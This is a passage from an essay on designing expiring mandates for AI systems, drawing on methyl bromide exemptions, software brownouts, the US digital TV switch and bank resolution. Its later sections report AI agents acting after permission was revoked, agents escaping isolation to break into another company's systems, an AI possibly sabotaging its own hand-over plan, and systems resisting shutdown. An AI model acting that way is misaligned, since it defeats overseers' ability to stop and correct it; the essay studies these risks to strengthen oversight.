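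The Council's rule against unrelated additions is a useful check that the US Congress lacks, but it only delayed supporters until they found a more suitable bill, because it restricts which bills can include an extension without addressing whether the extension is justified. A trial also needs a standard of success set in advance by the legislature, such as a minimum share of real incidents detected and a maximum number of false alarms. Without one, supporters can treat mixed results as a reason to keep testing.

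In March 2024 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to bring AI that affects people's safety or rights up to minimum standards by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. The standards included testing the system and assessing its risks. An agency could ask the budget office for up to one more year for a particular use. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which applies similar requirements to "high-impact" AI and gave agencies another 365 days to comply. A system that had been due to comply in December 2024 could therefore have until April 2026 without its agency applying for an extension, much as the Pentagon's second memo gave every user another month.

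Both memoranda also let an agency's own chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing and report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. These duties make waivers visible, which the Pentagon's rule is not known to do for its exemptions.

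The waiver process is weak because the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to keep the system, and often has the job of promoting AI there as well. The waiver also has no fixed end date. It can continue for as long as the officer thinks the reasons for it still hold, and those reasons get stronger as the agency comes to depend on the system. Under M-24-10, an outside office decided on extensions while the agency decided on its own waivers, so an agency that expected to be refused an extension had a reason to seek a waiver instead. Drafters should require both kinds of request to go to the same outside body.

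### How the methyl bromide exemptions shrank

Exemptions for critical uses can be temporary. Farmers pumped methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries reduced their use of the gas in steps from 1999 and had to end it by the start of 2005, apart from certain exemptions.

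At first the exemptions looked as if they might defeat the ban. For 2005 the United States alone received permission to use about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. American growers had strong political support and argued, sometimes correctly, that nothing else worked as well. But the exempted amount fell almost every year, to about 235 tonnes for 2016, after which the United States stopped requesting exemptions. The few remaining requests from developed countries, mainly for strawberry nursery plants in Australia and Canada, were for even smaller amounts.

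Each exemption covered a named crop or use and a stated quantity, normally for one year. If a government did nothing, the exemption ended. Each lapse affected only the growers covered by that exemption, which made it easier to bear, as with separate sunsets.

Growers had to show that they lacked a feasible substitute and that losing the gas would seriously disrupt their market. They also had to show that they were using as little as possible, and that someone was researching alternatives and trying to get them approved. An applicant who had done nothing since the previous year therefore had a weaker case, whereas a unit under the Pentagon's rule could in principle have made the same case twice.

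The growers' government could not grant the exemption itself. It sent the request to a committee of technical experts, which often recommended a smaller amount, and the treaty countries then decided together. Some of those countries had no wish to be generous, because their own growers competed in the same markets and had already given up the gas. The quantities were public, and a government that asked for as much as the year before had to explain why.

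The procedure worked partly because other fumigants, new growing methods and better plastic covers for the soil made the gas easier to replace, and because its price rose as supplies shrank. But the rules gave growers and chemical companies a reason to invest in those alternatives, because they could see that permission was running out. If no substitute had appeared, the countries would probably have kept granting exemptions, and arguably they would have been right to.

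The same treaty contains an exemption that did not shrink in this way. Countries may use unlimited amounts of methyl bromide to treat traded goods against pests, for example in timber or grain before shipment, without applying for permission each year. They still use thousands of tonnes a year. This is partly because importing countries often require the treatment, so exporters cannot choose another, and partly because governments never had to request the exemption again or justify its size.

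## Testing a lapse before it is needed

People who ask for an extension usually claim that the work cannot stop yet. The deciding body can hardly judge that claim if nobody has ever stopped the work, even briefly. A trial lapse is a planned suspension of a mandate, short enough to reverse, that tests whether the fallback mode is adequate.

An untested fallback is also worth less in a negotiation. In the earlier benefits example, the legislature valued a reduced service at 60 and a complete stop at −300. Suppose it thinks the reduced service has a 50 percent chance of working and that failure would mean a complete stop. A lapse is then worth −120 to it on average, so it would still accept a renewal that does more harm than good. If a successful trial raises the chance to 90 percent, a lapse is worth 24, and the legislature can refuse any renewal worth less than that. A failed trial strengthens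 the supplier's position, but there is still time to repair the fallback.

### Interrupting a service on purpose

Chubby, an internal "lock service" at Google, lets programs on many computers agree on which of them may change something they share. It failed so rarely that other teams built services that depended on it, and those services failed when it did. So Google's engineers began to take Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large systems, explains that users build on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

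If engineers promise that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, it may be down for about two hours and ten minutes in a 90-day quarter. If faults have used ten minutes, the engineers can schedule up to two hours of planned downtime. A council could write a similar allowance into its mandate by promising that its repair system will be available on only 98 percent of working days. It could then suspend the system for about five days a year without breaking that promise, starting in the first year, while its engineers still remember how to plan repairs.

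Google used Chubby's outages to stop dependence from building up on a service it intended to keep. Software companies also schedule short interruptions, often called brownouts, before they remove a feature for good. In *Deprecating password authentication* (2020), the code-hosting company GitHub announced two three-hour interruptions on 30 September, two more on 28 October and the final removal on 13 November. GitHub wanted to set off alarms in its customers' systems so that they would find any program still logging in the old way. GitHub's *Brownout Notice* (2021) scheduled a 24-hour interruption and a later 48-hour one for another login method that the company was retiring.

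Atlassian's *Deprecation notice* sets out a more gradual schedule for ending "app passwords", which programs used to reach its code-hosting site, Bitbucket. The company planned four interruptions a day for seven weeks in 2026, with removal on 28 July.

| Week beginning | Length of each interruption | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 16 June | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
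| 23 June | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 30 June | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 7 July | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 14 July | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 21 July | 5 hours | 20 hours |

By the last week the old passwords would work for only four hours a day, so removing them entirely would change little. This taper by time may suit functions that are hard to divide by case or district.

Customers' comments under the notice show why one interruption is not enough. One customer replaced its passwords after the first interruption, thought it had finished, and had another failure nine days later. Another said the replacement for the passwords did not work at all, a problem better discovered in June than on 28 July. Several complained that the change made needless work. One had noticed no interruptions after the first day despite looking for them.

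Brownouts work only if users believe the final date is real. In its book on software engineering, Google reports that warnings without a deadline rarely make teams move, and that the people retiring a system need the power to break the programs of anyone who ignores the deadline. They also need staff to help users move, or the users will resent the work and put it off. Even then, the last program still using the system may be one the whole company depends on, and nobody will want to break it. A series of brownouts at least lets them identify that program months ahead.

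### Switching off analogue television

Households are harder to prepare than computer programs, which tend to fail in ways their owners can see and repair. The American switch to digital television is a well-documented attempt to prepare households. Congress had ordered full-power stations to end analogue broadcasts on 17 February 2009. Homes with cable or satellite would notice little, but a home with an old television and an antenna would need a converter box costing $40 to $70. The government offered each home up to two $40 coupons towards the boxes.

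The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) arranged a trial in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations switched off their analogue signals at noon on 8 September 2008. According to Kruger's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009), about 14,000 of the area's roughly 180,000 households with televisions relied on antennas. In the next five days the FCC's helpline received 1,828 calls, equal to 1 percent of all households with televisions but, according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Updates Congress on Wilmington Analog Shutdown*, more than 10 percent of those that relied on antennas.

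Only 5 percent of the callers had not known about the switch. Far more had trouble with converter boxes (18 percent) or with antennas and reception (23 percent). The largest group, 30 percent, lived outside the Wilmington area and had lost an NBC station whose digital signal did not reach them, so officials would have missed the most common complaint if they had counted only local calls.

The trial changed the national plan. Officials had concentrated on telling people the date, but now they urged them to set up their converter boxes early. In Wilmington, stations had also kept a message on their analogue channels explaining what had happened and where to get help. The law would have forbidden this after the national deadline, so in December 2008 Congress allowed stations to keep an analogue signal for 30 days, but only to broadcast emergency news and information about the switch. This was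 a good fallback by the two-part test, because viewers without a converter box could still learn that a hurricane was coming, but had a strong reason to get a box since there was nothing else to watch.

The Wilmington test did not reveal the problem that delayed the national switch, because one small area could not use up a national budget. In early January 2009 the coupon programme reached its spending limit, and the waiting list grew to more than 4 million coupons. Six days before the switch was due, President Obama signed a law postponing it to 12 June, and Congress soon provided another $650 million for coupons and publicity. Opponents of the delay had argued that it would confuse viewers and force stations to pay for two signals for longer.

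Stations could still switch early, and 637 of them, or 36 percent, had done so by 17 February. Most of these stations were in small markets and the change affected only 2.5 percent of households, but some people saw it as a second rehearsal. The helpline received 27,764 calls on 17 February, according to FCC (2009). On 21 May, stations in more than 125 markets interrupted their analogue programmes for several minutes, which produced 55,000 calls (TV Technology's *‘Soft test’ warning generates 55,000 calls to FCC helpline*).

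The four-month delay came with money for what had run short, unlike an extension that nobody uses to prepare. Advanced Television's *2.8m US homes not ready for switchover* (2009) reports that the number of completely unready homes fell from 5.8 million in February to 2.8 million on the eve of the switch. Some of those households would have prepared anyway, since the number had already been falling for months.

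On 12 June the remaining 971 full-power TV stations switched to all-digital broadcasting. The FCC's *Full-Power TV Broadcasters Go All-Digital* (2009) reported no widespread disruption. It counted 317,450 calls that day, which 4,000 staff answered after an average wait of 4.6 minutes. In 87 markets, 121 stations showed the emergency signal.

The trials had predicted the kinds of problems callers would have better than the number of calls. Converter boxes and reception were again among the most common problems, and staff solved most of the box problems by telling callers to rescan for channels. In January the FCC had prepared for 2.15 million calls in the week of the switch. Its line received about 900,000, a total that combines the FCC's own count up to the Friday with the weekend figures in Sound & Vision's *FCC Gets 900,000 DTV Panic Calls*. David Rehr, the head of the broadcasters' association,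 had used Wilmington and the short interruptions to forecast about two million calls over five days, though his figure included calls to stations and other helplines. Part of the error arose because far fewer homes were unready by June.

### How to run a trial lapse

Suppose the council wants to know whether its engineers, using a simple formula to rank defects, can replace the repair system. The city has ten similar districts. A trial might go as follows.

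1. **Choose one district.** It should resemble the rest of the city. Wilmington was a fairly easy place to start, because only 8 percent of its viewers relied on antennas, compared with 12 percent nationwide (Los Angeles Times' *Digital TV test shows the FCC will need more phones* (2008)).
2. **Set the standard first.** The council decides what counts as success, such as making every dangerous defect safe within three days, and when to stop the trial early. An outside auditor should judge the result, since the supplier benefits if the trial goes badly.
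3. **Announce the date.** Residents need to know whom to call, and contractors need to know who will give them orders.
4. **Switch the system off.** Someone then has to check that it really is off and that engineers are not quietly consulting it.
5. **Measure.** The auditor records missed defects, delays, complaints and hours worked, including in neighbouring districts.
6. **Repair and repeat.** The council fixes what went wrong, tries the same district again, and then moves to three districts and finally to all ten.

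The trial needs to grow partly because a small one can't rule out a high failure rate. If the district has 15 dangerous defects in a month and the engineers make all of them safe in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). With 150 defects and no failures, the limit falls to 2 percent.

The council should write these trials into the original mandate, with dates, because otherwise a supplier can refuse them or charge extra for each one. The last trial should end at least six months before the sunset, so that the results are public before anyone negotiates the renewal. If the council waits for a convenient time, it will probably never hold a trial, because switching off a working service looks like needless trouble.

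### Banks' plans for their own failure

In 2008 governments rescued large banks because a sudden failure could have cut off payments and credit and brought down other banks. With that risk in place, few people would have believed a promise to let the next large bank fail. Regulators therefore began to plan for resolution. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulation, defines resolution in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) as managing a failing institution so that its vital functions continue while shareholders and creditors, not taxpayers, bear the losses.

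*The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (Expert Group on Banking Stability, 2023), commissioned by the Swiss finance ministry, describes the plans Switzerland requires for large banks. The bank writes a recovery plan for saving itself without state help and an emergency plan for keeping its essential Swiss services running. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, writes a resolution plan for restructuring the bank or closing parts of it.

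The main tool in the plan for Credit Suisse was a "bail-in", which turns certain bonds into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, owes 85 to depositors and other lenders and 9 to the holders of these bonds, and so has capital of 6. If it loses 5, it has 1 left and is close to failure. Cancelling the 9 it owes to bondholders raises its capital to 10. The bondholders receive shares, the old shareholders lose theirs, and the bank can reopen without public money to cover its losses, though it may still need large emergency loans from the central bank.

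Credit Suisse appeared well prepared. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank had earned full marks for resolution planning only months before its rescue. FINMA and foreign regulators had jointly prepared and rehearsed its resolution. According to the Financial Stability Board, a full bail-in would have left the bank with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-adjusted assets.

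After years of scandals, Credit Suisse customers began making large withdrawals in October 2022, and a second run started in March 2023. By Sunday 19 March the bank could not continue alone. The authorities could have carried out the resolution plan, taken the bank into public ownership or arranged a merger with its rival UBS. They used emergency law to arrange the merger. It came with a state guarantee of up to 9 billion Swiss francs against losses and credit lines of up to 250 billion for the two banks. UBS gave up the guarantee that summer, and the state made a profit on its guarantees.

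The authorities said that the merger carried fewer "execution risks" and that resolution, which nobody had ever used on a global bank of this kind, might have set off a financial crisis. They also doubted that the plan would restore confidence. That doubt seems reasonable, because a bail-in would have added a lot of capital to a bank that still met its capital requirements when its customers fled. The Expert Group could not establish whether the plan would have worked, and noted that the authorities had not yet justified their choice in detail.

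The plan convinced the foreign regulators who helped prepare it, and they told both reviews they would have supported it. But the Swiss officials who would have had to answer for the result preferred something simpler. Several people told the Expert Group that this decision had left some foreign regulators less confident that Switzerland would ever carry out such a plan, even though it now has no second global bank that could take over UBS.

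American authorities had much less of a plan for Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month. They moved its business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps a failed one's services running, and did not rescue its shareholders or unsecured creditors. But they also used a "systemic risk exception" to protect deposits above the insurance limit, because they feared that depositors at similar banks would panic. The bank's owners lost money, which satisfies half of the two-part test. However, the authorities could not bear the law's default outcome and changed it within days. Large depositors may expect the same protection next time.

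Defenders of resolution planning reply that a plan can be useful even if no one carries it out. FINMA (2023) quoted its chief executive, Urban Angehrn, as saying that the authorities had options "that simply did not exist ten years ago". The Financial Stability Board agrees, and reports that FINMA would have enforced the plan if the merger talks had failed that Sunday. Both bodies had reason to defend a system they had helped to build, but the setter model supports their claim. UBS was the only buyer in the talks, and a government with no alternative would have had to accept almost any terms. How much the plan improved those terms depends on whether UBS believed that the Swiss authorities would use it.

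A live trial would not have settled the question, because announcing that a bank will close for a test would start a run. Regulators can practise valuing the bank, preparing the documents and taking the decision, but they cannot rehearse how depositors will react. When a trial would cause the harm it is meant to prevent, the best substitute may be to observe real failures of smaller institutions, as long as the authorities let them fail under the ordinary rules.

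### What a trial cannot show

A successful trial in one district may depend on help from the other nine. Suppose the trial takes 300 hours of engineers' time in a month, and the city's engineers have 1,600 hours to spare. The trial goes well, but a lapse in all ten districts would need 3,000 hours. Shared resources also ran short at a larger scale with the television coupons and with Waymo's remote assistants, who had coped with smaller power cuts. The auditor should list everything the trial district shared with the rest of the city and check whether there is enough for every district at once.

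Short trials also miss problems that build up slowly. Under the fallback described earlier, engineers complete 200 of the 1,000 repairs needed each month, including all 150 dangerous ones, and the other 800 wait. If 2 percent of the waiting defects become dangerous each month, the first month adds at most 16, which the engineers can handle, so a one-month trial would show no problem. After four months, 3,200 repairs are waiting and 64 of them become dangerous each month. Together with the usual 150, that makes 214 dangerous repairs a month, more than the 200 the engineers can complete.

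Announcing a trial also changes behaviour. Staff postpone holidays, contractors finish urgent jobs the week before, and residents save minor complaints until the system returns. The council can reduce this by announcing the month of a later trial but not the day, provided the emergency number works throughout. Even then, everyone knows the old system is coming back, which is the main difference between a trial and a real lapse. After a real lapse, the supplier's staff move to other work, and the council may be unable to restore the system if the fallback fails.

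For these reasons a failure in a trial is stronger evidence than a success. A fallback that cannot cope with one district for a week, with notice, will not cope with the whole city. Success justifies only a longer trial, and the final trial should cover every district for at least a month in winter, when the roads are at their worst.

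## Adjusting the design when an AI system holds the authority

When an agency's mandate lapses, its staff stop signing orders because they no longer have the legal power to sign them. An AI system's authority also exists as passwords, digital keys and entries in other computers' lists of permitted users. Until someone removes these, the council's repair system could go on paying invoices after its sunset. But a drafter can also use the keys to enforce the sunset by requiring them to expire automatically.

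### Keys that expire

The idea comes from a computing problem of the 1980s. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and a copy went out of date when someone changed the original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed giving each workstation a lease on the file, a right that ends after a fixed time unless renewed. With a ten-second lease, a workstation can use its copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file has changed. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until the workstation holding the lease approves the change or the lease runs out. If that workstation crashes, the wait is at most ten seconds, and nobody has to reach the machine.

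Short leases limit the damage from a holder that stops responding, but the holder has to renew them more often. On the system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a ten-second lease cut the traffic from checking files to a tenth of what checking at every use would have produced, and longer leases saved little more.

Several recent proposals apply the same idea to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent borrows extra permissions for a limited time, such as 60 minutes to read something and 20 minutes to change it. The service that issued the permission withdraws it when the time is up, whether or not the agent cooperates. *Lingering Authority* (2026) adds that a coding agent's temporary permission should end with the part of the task that needed it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*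 (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the keys, so the agent never has a reusable one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that something outside the AI model must decide whether to grant access, because otherwise anyone who hijacks the model can grant themselves access.

Expiring keys do not amount to a sunset if software renews them automatically. A 20-minute key needs more than 26,000 renewals a year, and no official could consider each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people tire of overly frequent approval requests and start giving broad approvals that the software stores.

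It makes more sense for the councillors to vote on the mandate rarely, perhaps every two years, and for the issuing service to enforce their decision by checking that the mandate is still in force before it issues each key. If the councillors do nothing, the last key expires within 20 minutes of the sunset. During a wind-down, the service can issue keys only for repairs on the list of open work, so the ban on new work no longer depends on the holder obeying it.

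For the slower, human renewal, Cyber Daily's opinion article *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* recommends an "authority lease". The lease would name a responsible person and a purpose, list what the agent may use and do, and set an end date and the evidence needed for renewal. The article suggests trying this on three agents for 30 days and counting, among other things, how many permissions the owners remove when they renew. This is an easy way to check whether owners are reviewing what they renew. If a department has renewed twenty agents and removed no permissions, its managers are probably approving the renewals without reading them.

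### When nobody answers the check

A web browser can ask a server whether someone has cancelled a site's security certificate. If the server does not answer and the browser connects anyway, the check "fails open". An AI mandate with such a check has automatic continuation built into its software, even if its written terms say the authority ends unless someone renews it. The authority continues until a cancellation gets through, so anyone who wants it to continue has a reason to keep the checking server offline.

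By contrast, *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends that a system not act when it cannot confirm its authority, even if the cause is only a network failure.

This stricter rule can stop the repair system abruptly by accident, because a fault at the issuing service would shut it down although nobody had voted to end its authority. Longer-lasting keys reduce that risk. If a key lasts 20 minutes and the system renews it every ten, the system always has at least ten minutes left and can keep working through any shorter fault. A key that lasts a day would cover most faults, but could also let the system keep acting for up to a day after its authority lapses. The council might therefore allow long-lasting keys for closing a dangerous road and only short-lived ones for spending money.

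The fallback mode should start whenever the keys expire, whatever the reason. A reviewer should also have someone disconnect the system from the issuing service to see what happens, since the supplier's description may be wrong.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. When tasks take that long, an AI system's authority will often expire in the middle of one.

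Ending the agent's program may not end the task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has reserved something with an outside company and left a message in a queue for another program. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the key and sees the agent's program close, but the other program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Two common standards for connecting agents treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that all the work has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents and found that none fully carried out commands to pause, cancel or time out.

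Checking authority where an action takes effect, such as at the bank that makes a payment, is safer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, withdrew approvals while agents were working. When the agents received no notice, all five models mostly completed the task anyway, even if they could have looked up the change. In a set of programming tasks, three of the models tried to release software after losing permission. All twelve releases went through when the receiving service did not check for a live approval, and none did when it checked at the moment of release. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use and which the instructions had named as the fallback. This suggests that an agent can make good use of a reduced role if someone has specified it beforehand.

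The drafter still has to decide what happens to each unfinished task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the main options, which are to stop at once, finish the current step, or undo the work and hand over to the user. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how undoing might work. The system returns to a saved earlier state and takes a compensating action, where one exists, for each step that has already had an effect. These proposals supply the mechanisms, but the choice depends on the task. For the repair system, the rules might be:

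| State of the task | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has taken effect yet | A draft repair plan | Cancel it and keep the draft |
| Stopping now is more dangerous than going on | A half-completed traffic diversion | Finish the diversion within a fixed time, then hand over |
| Someone can undo it cheaply | A provisional booking for a digger | Reverse it |
| Nobody can undo it, or it needs judgement | A road that a contractor has dug up | Pass it to an engineer |
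| Nobody knows whether it took effect | A payment with no reply from the bank | Find out before doing anything else |

The last row matters because sending the payment again might pay the contractor twice, while dropping it might leave the contractor unpaid. Zhu and Wang's system reports such cases as "indeterminate" and never counts them as finished just because time has passed.

To reverse a step, the system may need the authority it has just lost. The mandate can leave it with limited permission to close listed tasks, or give the successor the power to reverse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the duty to reverse an agent's effects, where necessary, to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in.

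Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a director at Meta who could not use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting her emails. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The issuing service should therefore stop an agent from beginning an irreversible task that it is unlikely to finish before the sunset, just as an automated car should not begin a lane change it cannot complete.

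If a council and a water company share an AI agent, shutting it down when the council's mandate lapses would also stop the water company's work. But leaving it running might let it finish the council's tasks under the water company's permission. Zhu and Wang let an agent continue a task only after a new check confirms that another valid permission covers exactly that task.

### Reviews that come too late

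Officials may schedule a review when they barely depend on a system, and come to depend on it heavily long before the review takes place. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure was for August, and Anthropic put the February figure at under 1 percent.

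Suppose an organisation granted a similar mandate in February with a yearly review, and its staff could take back at most 10 percent of the work at short notice. If the AI system's share of the work rose from 1 to 26 percent by the same amount each month, the share would pass that limit in the third month. If it grew by the same proportion each month, it would pass the limit in the fifth. In both cases, the review would come more than seven months after the limit was passed.

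Anthropic's figure is a rough guide to dependence. The company used ratings from its own models, and its staff supervised the work and might have been able to lead more of it if they had to. A company that builds AI will also adopt it faster than a city council. But a council could adopt it quickly too, for instance by installing a better model and laying off half its planners in the same budget.

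The mandate should therefore come up for review on a fixed date or when the system's share of the work exceeds what the fallback can absorb, whichever comes first. The system should take on no further work until the council has voted. Otherwise the review would come too late, because the council could no longer manage without the system. Someone other than the supplier should measure the system's share and count how many employees have recently done the work unaided.

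### When the AI plans its own replacement

Agency heads usually argue for their agency's renewal, but an AI system may do much more. Officials who use it for most of their paperwork will probably ask it to draft the hand-over plan, estimate the cost of a lapse and summarise its own record for the renewal vote. The system may also run the fallback mode, if the supposedly simpler software calls the same model.

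If the system does weak work on the hand-over plan, officials may not notice. A plan that leaves out two contractors or allows too little time for training looks like any other plan until the system's authority lapses. Its failure then seems to prove that the city needs the system. The council may never find out whether the flaw was deliberate or an ordinary mistake. In either case, it needs someone who does not rely on the same system to find the flaw beforehand.

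*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on the legal power to halt AI, discusses a similar problem in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy addresses the possibility that AI systems could one day do much of the analysis behind assessments of their own risk, and could be able to obscure evidence. It would hold such analyses to very high standards of evidence. Perez thinks this is a poor response to a system that can obscure the evidence itself.

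A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious omission. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of these omissions, whatever their cause, reduces the risk to 2 percent. A second copy of the same model may miss what the first one missed and leave the risk close to 10 percent. Another company's model is probably better, although it may miss some of the same things. A trial lapse is the strongest check because it tests the plan on actual roads.

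Reviewers can be useful even if they know less than the system. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares them to judges who review expert agencies. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's decision is technically right, but they can require the agency to give its real reasons and consider all the evidence. The council's auditor could likewise ask for the plan's assumptions and rejected alternatives, then compare them with records that the system cannot edit.

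The comparison is weaker on whether the stated reasons are the real ones, since a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will eventually give people better assurance about a model's reasons than they have about a human official's. Until then, the system can supply data and a first draft, but people should write the final plan, set the standard for the trial and control the keys.

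### Ordinary expiry and loss of trust

Granting a wind-down period assumes that the holder is fit to finish its work. This is usually true when a contract runs out or a cheaper system becomes available. But if the council is ending the mandate because the system hid its mistakes, nine more months would spare residents a disruption while keeping them under the authority of a system that the council no longer trusts. The Pentagon likewise kept using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

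Perez points out that safety standards for machinery already distinguish two kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately, and the other brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. The choice depends on what the machine is doing, because an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause an explosion or a leak. For the same reason, an AI system's mandate needs written procedures for both an immediate stop and a controlled one.

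| | Ordinary expiry | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The sunset | An order from a named official, with reasons |
| The system's keys | Cover only open work, then run out | Stop working everywhere at once |
| Unfinished tasks | The system closes those on the list | People decide about each one |
| New cases | The successor takes them | The fallback mode takes them, without the same model |
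| Hand-over files | The system prepares them | An auditor rebuilds them from separate records |
| Past decisions | They stand, with the usual right of appeal | Officials recheck them, the most dangerous first |
| Return to service | A new vote | Evidence that the fault is gone, then a return in stages |

A good fallback is even more valuable once the council no longer trusts the system, because it lets the council stop the system on weaker evidence. Suppose a sudden stop would do 50 units of harm, an untrustworthy system would do 500 during the wind-down, and a trustworthy one would do none. The council should then stop the system at once if the chance that it is untrustworthy exceeds 10 percent. If a tested fallback reduces the harm of a sudden stop to 10 units, the threshold falls to 2 percent.

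The United States made a stop of the second kind in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic considered the method narrow and already known. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. Few people can have come to depend on Fable 5 so soon after its release. The same order against a model that a city had relied on for five years would have caused sudden and serious disruption.

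Carrying out such an order is harder when several companies run parts of the system. Perez lists six places to stop an agent:

- the model
- its connections to other software
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips
- the power supply.

Different companies usually control the places where an AI system can be stopped, and stopping it at one may leave work running elsewhere. Cutting the power can also destroy records that an investigator needs. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone might have stopped an agent, the most common obstacle was a lack of technical means. The mandate should therefore name who acts at each place and require them to practise together. Where the system controls physical equipment, Perez would add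 a manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

A fast procedure is open to abuse, because opponents of a mandate could allege a loss of trust to avoid the wind-down. Perez proposes that emergency orders to halt AI carry stated reasons, prompt review, conditions for restarting, and an expiry after a short period unless officials show again that the order is necessary. These limits protect the supplier, but if officials miss the deadline, a dangerous system could restart automatically. A council could compromise by letting the harmless powers return when the order expires, while requiring a vote to restore the power to spend or to change the system's own rules.

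### When the AI far exceeds its overseers

Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company is least certain about whether anyone could keep such systems aligned with human aims, and it warns that rare faults might compound until people lost control. It also thinks the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. An end date on an AI's authority would be one such option, but in that future it might become a mere formality.

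One reason for doubt is that good behaviour would become weak evidence of safety. A very capable system could anticipate which abuses its overseers would notice and avoid only those. Perez notes that fewer warning signs might then mean the danger had become harder to see. A legislature that renewed the mandate because of the system's clean record would be relying on evidence that a dangerous system could also produce.

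The legislature's bargaining position would weaken too, even if the AI behaved perfectly. In the earlier example, the legislature valued the mandate at 100 and the reduced, human-run fallback at 60, so it could lose at most 40 in a bad renewal. If better AI raises the mandate's value to 1,000 and the fallback is still worth 60, the most it can lose rises to 940. The legislature would then accept much worse terms to avoid the fallback, even though the fallback is as good as before. In practice the fallback would probably get worse as well, as people lost the skills to run it.

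A capable system might also evade the stop. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from, but a more capable group might have kept copies or keys elsewhere. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

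This complicates the second half of the two-part test. A supplier who would lose money if the authority lapsed has a reason to offer better terms, but an AI system whose goals depend on staying in operation has a reason to prevent the lapse, and a learning system may learn that disabling its off switch helps it. The supplier should therefore bear the loss, and the system should have no stake in renewal. Engineers have made progress on removing that stake but, as Perez observes, have no robust solution yet.

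There is still a reasonable case for keeping the end date. Caputo points out that legislatures have long overseen agencies that know more than they do. Renewal is also only partly a question of expertise. Even if an AI knows far better than any councillor how to repair roads, it shouldn't necessarily decide how much residents pay for them or which neighbourhood comes first. A periodic vote keeps those choices with people who answer to the residents.

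An end date also works when nobody makes the correct judgement at the right moment. Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. If the overseers are confused, divided or slow, the system stops, whereas with an ordinary off switch it would keep running. But this protection fails if the AI can persuade the overseers to renew, or if it runs the service that issues the renewals.

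The argument that an end date is a formality seems stronger the closer a single system comes to doing everything. Agencies are made up of people who work at human speed, cannot copy themselves and give reasons a judge can follow, so their history offers limited reassurance about a system without those limits. An end date is more likely to work if it applies to many narrow mandates while people can still bear to lose each one. A legislature that kept the mandate narrow, holding its value at 300 units instead of 1,000, could lose at most 240 in a bad renewal but would forgo 700 units of benefit. It would also have to make that choice before the system became indispensable.

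## Worked example: an expiring mandate for an AI that decides benefit claims

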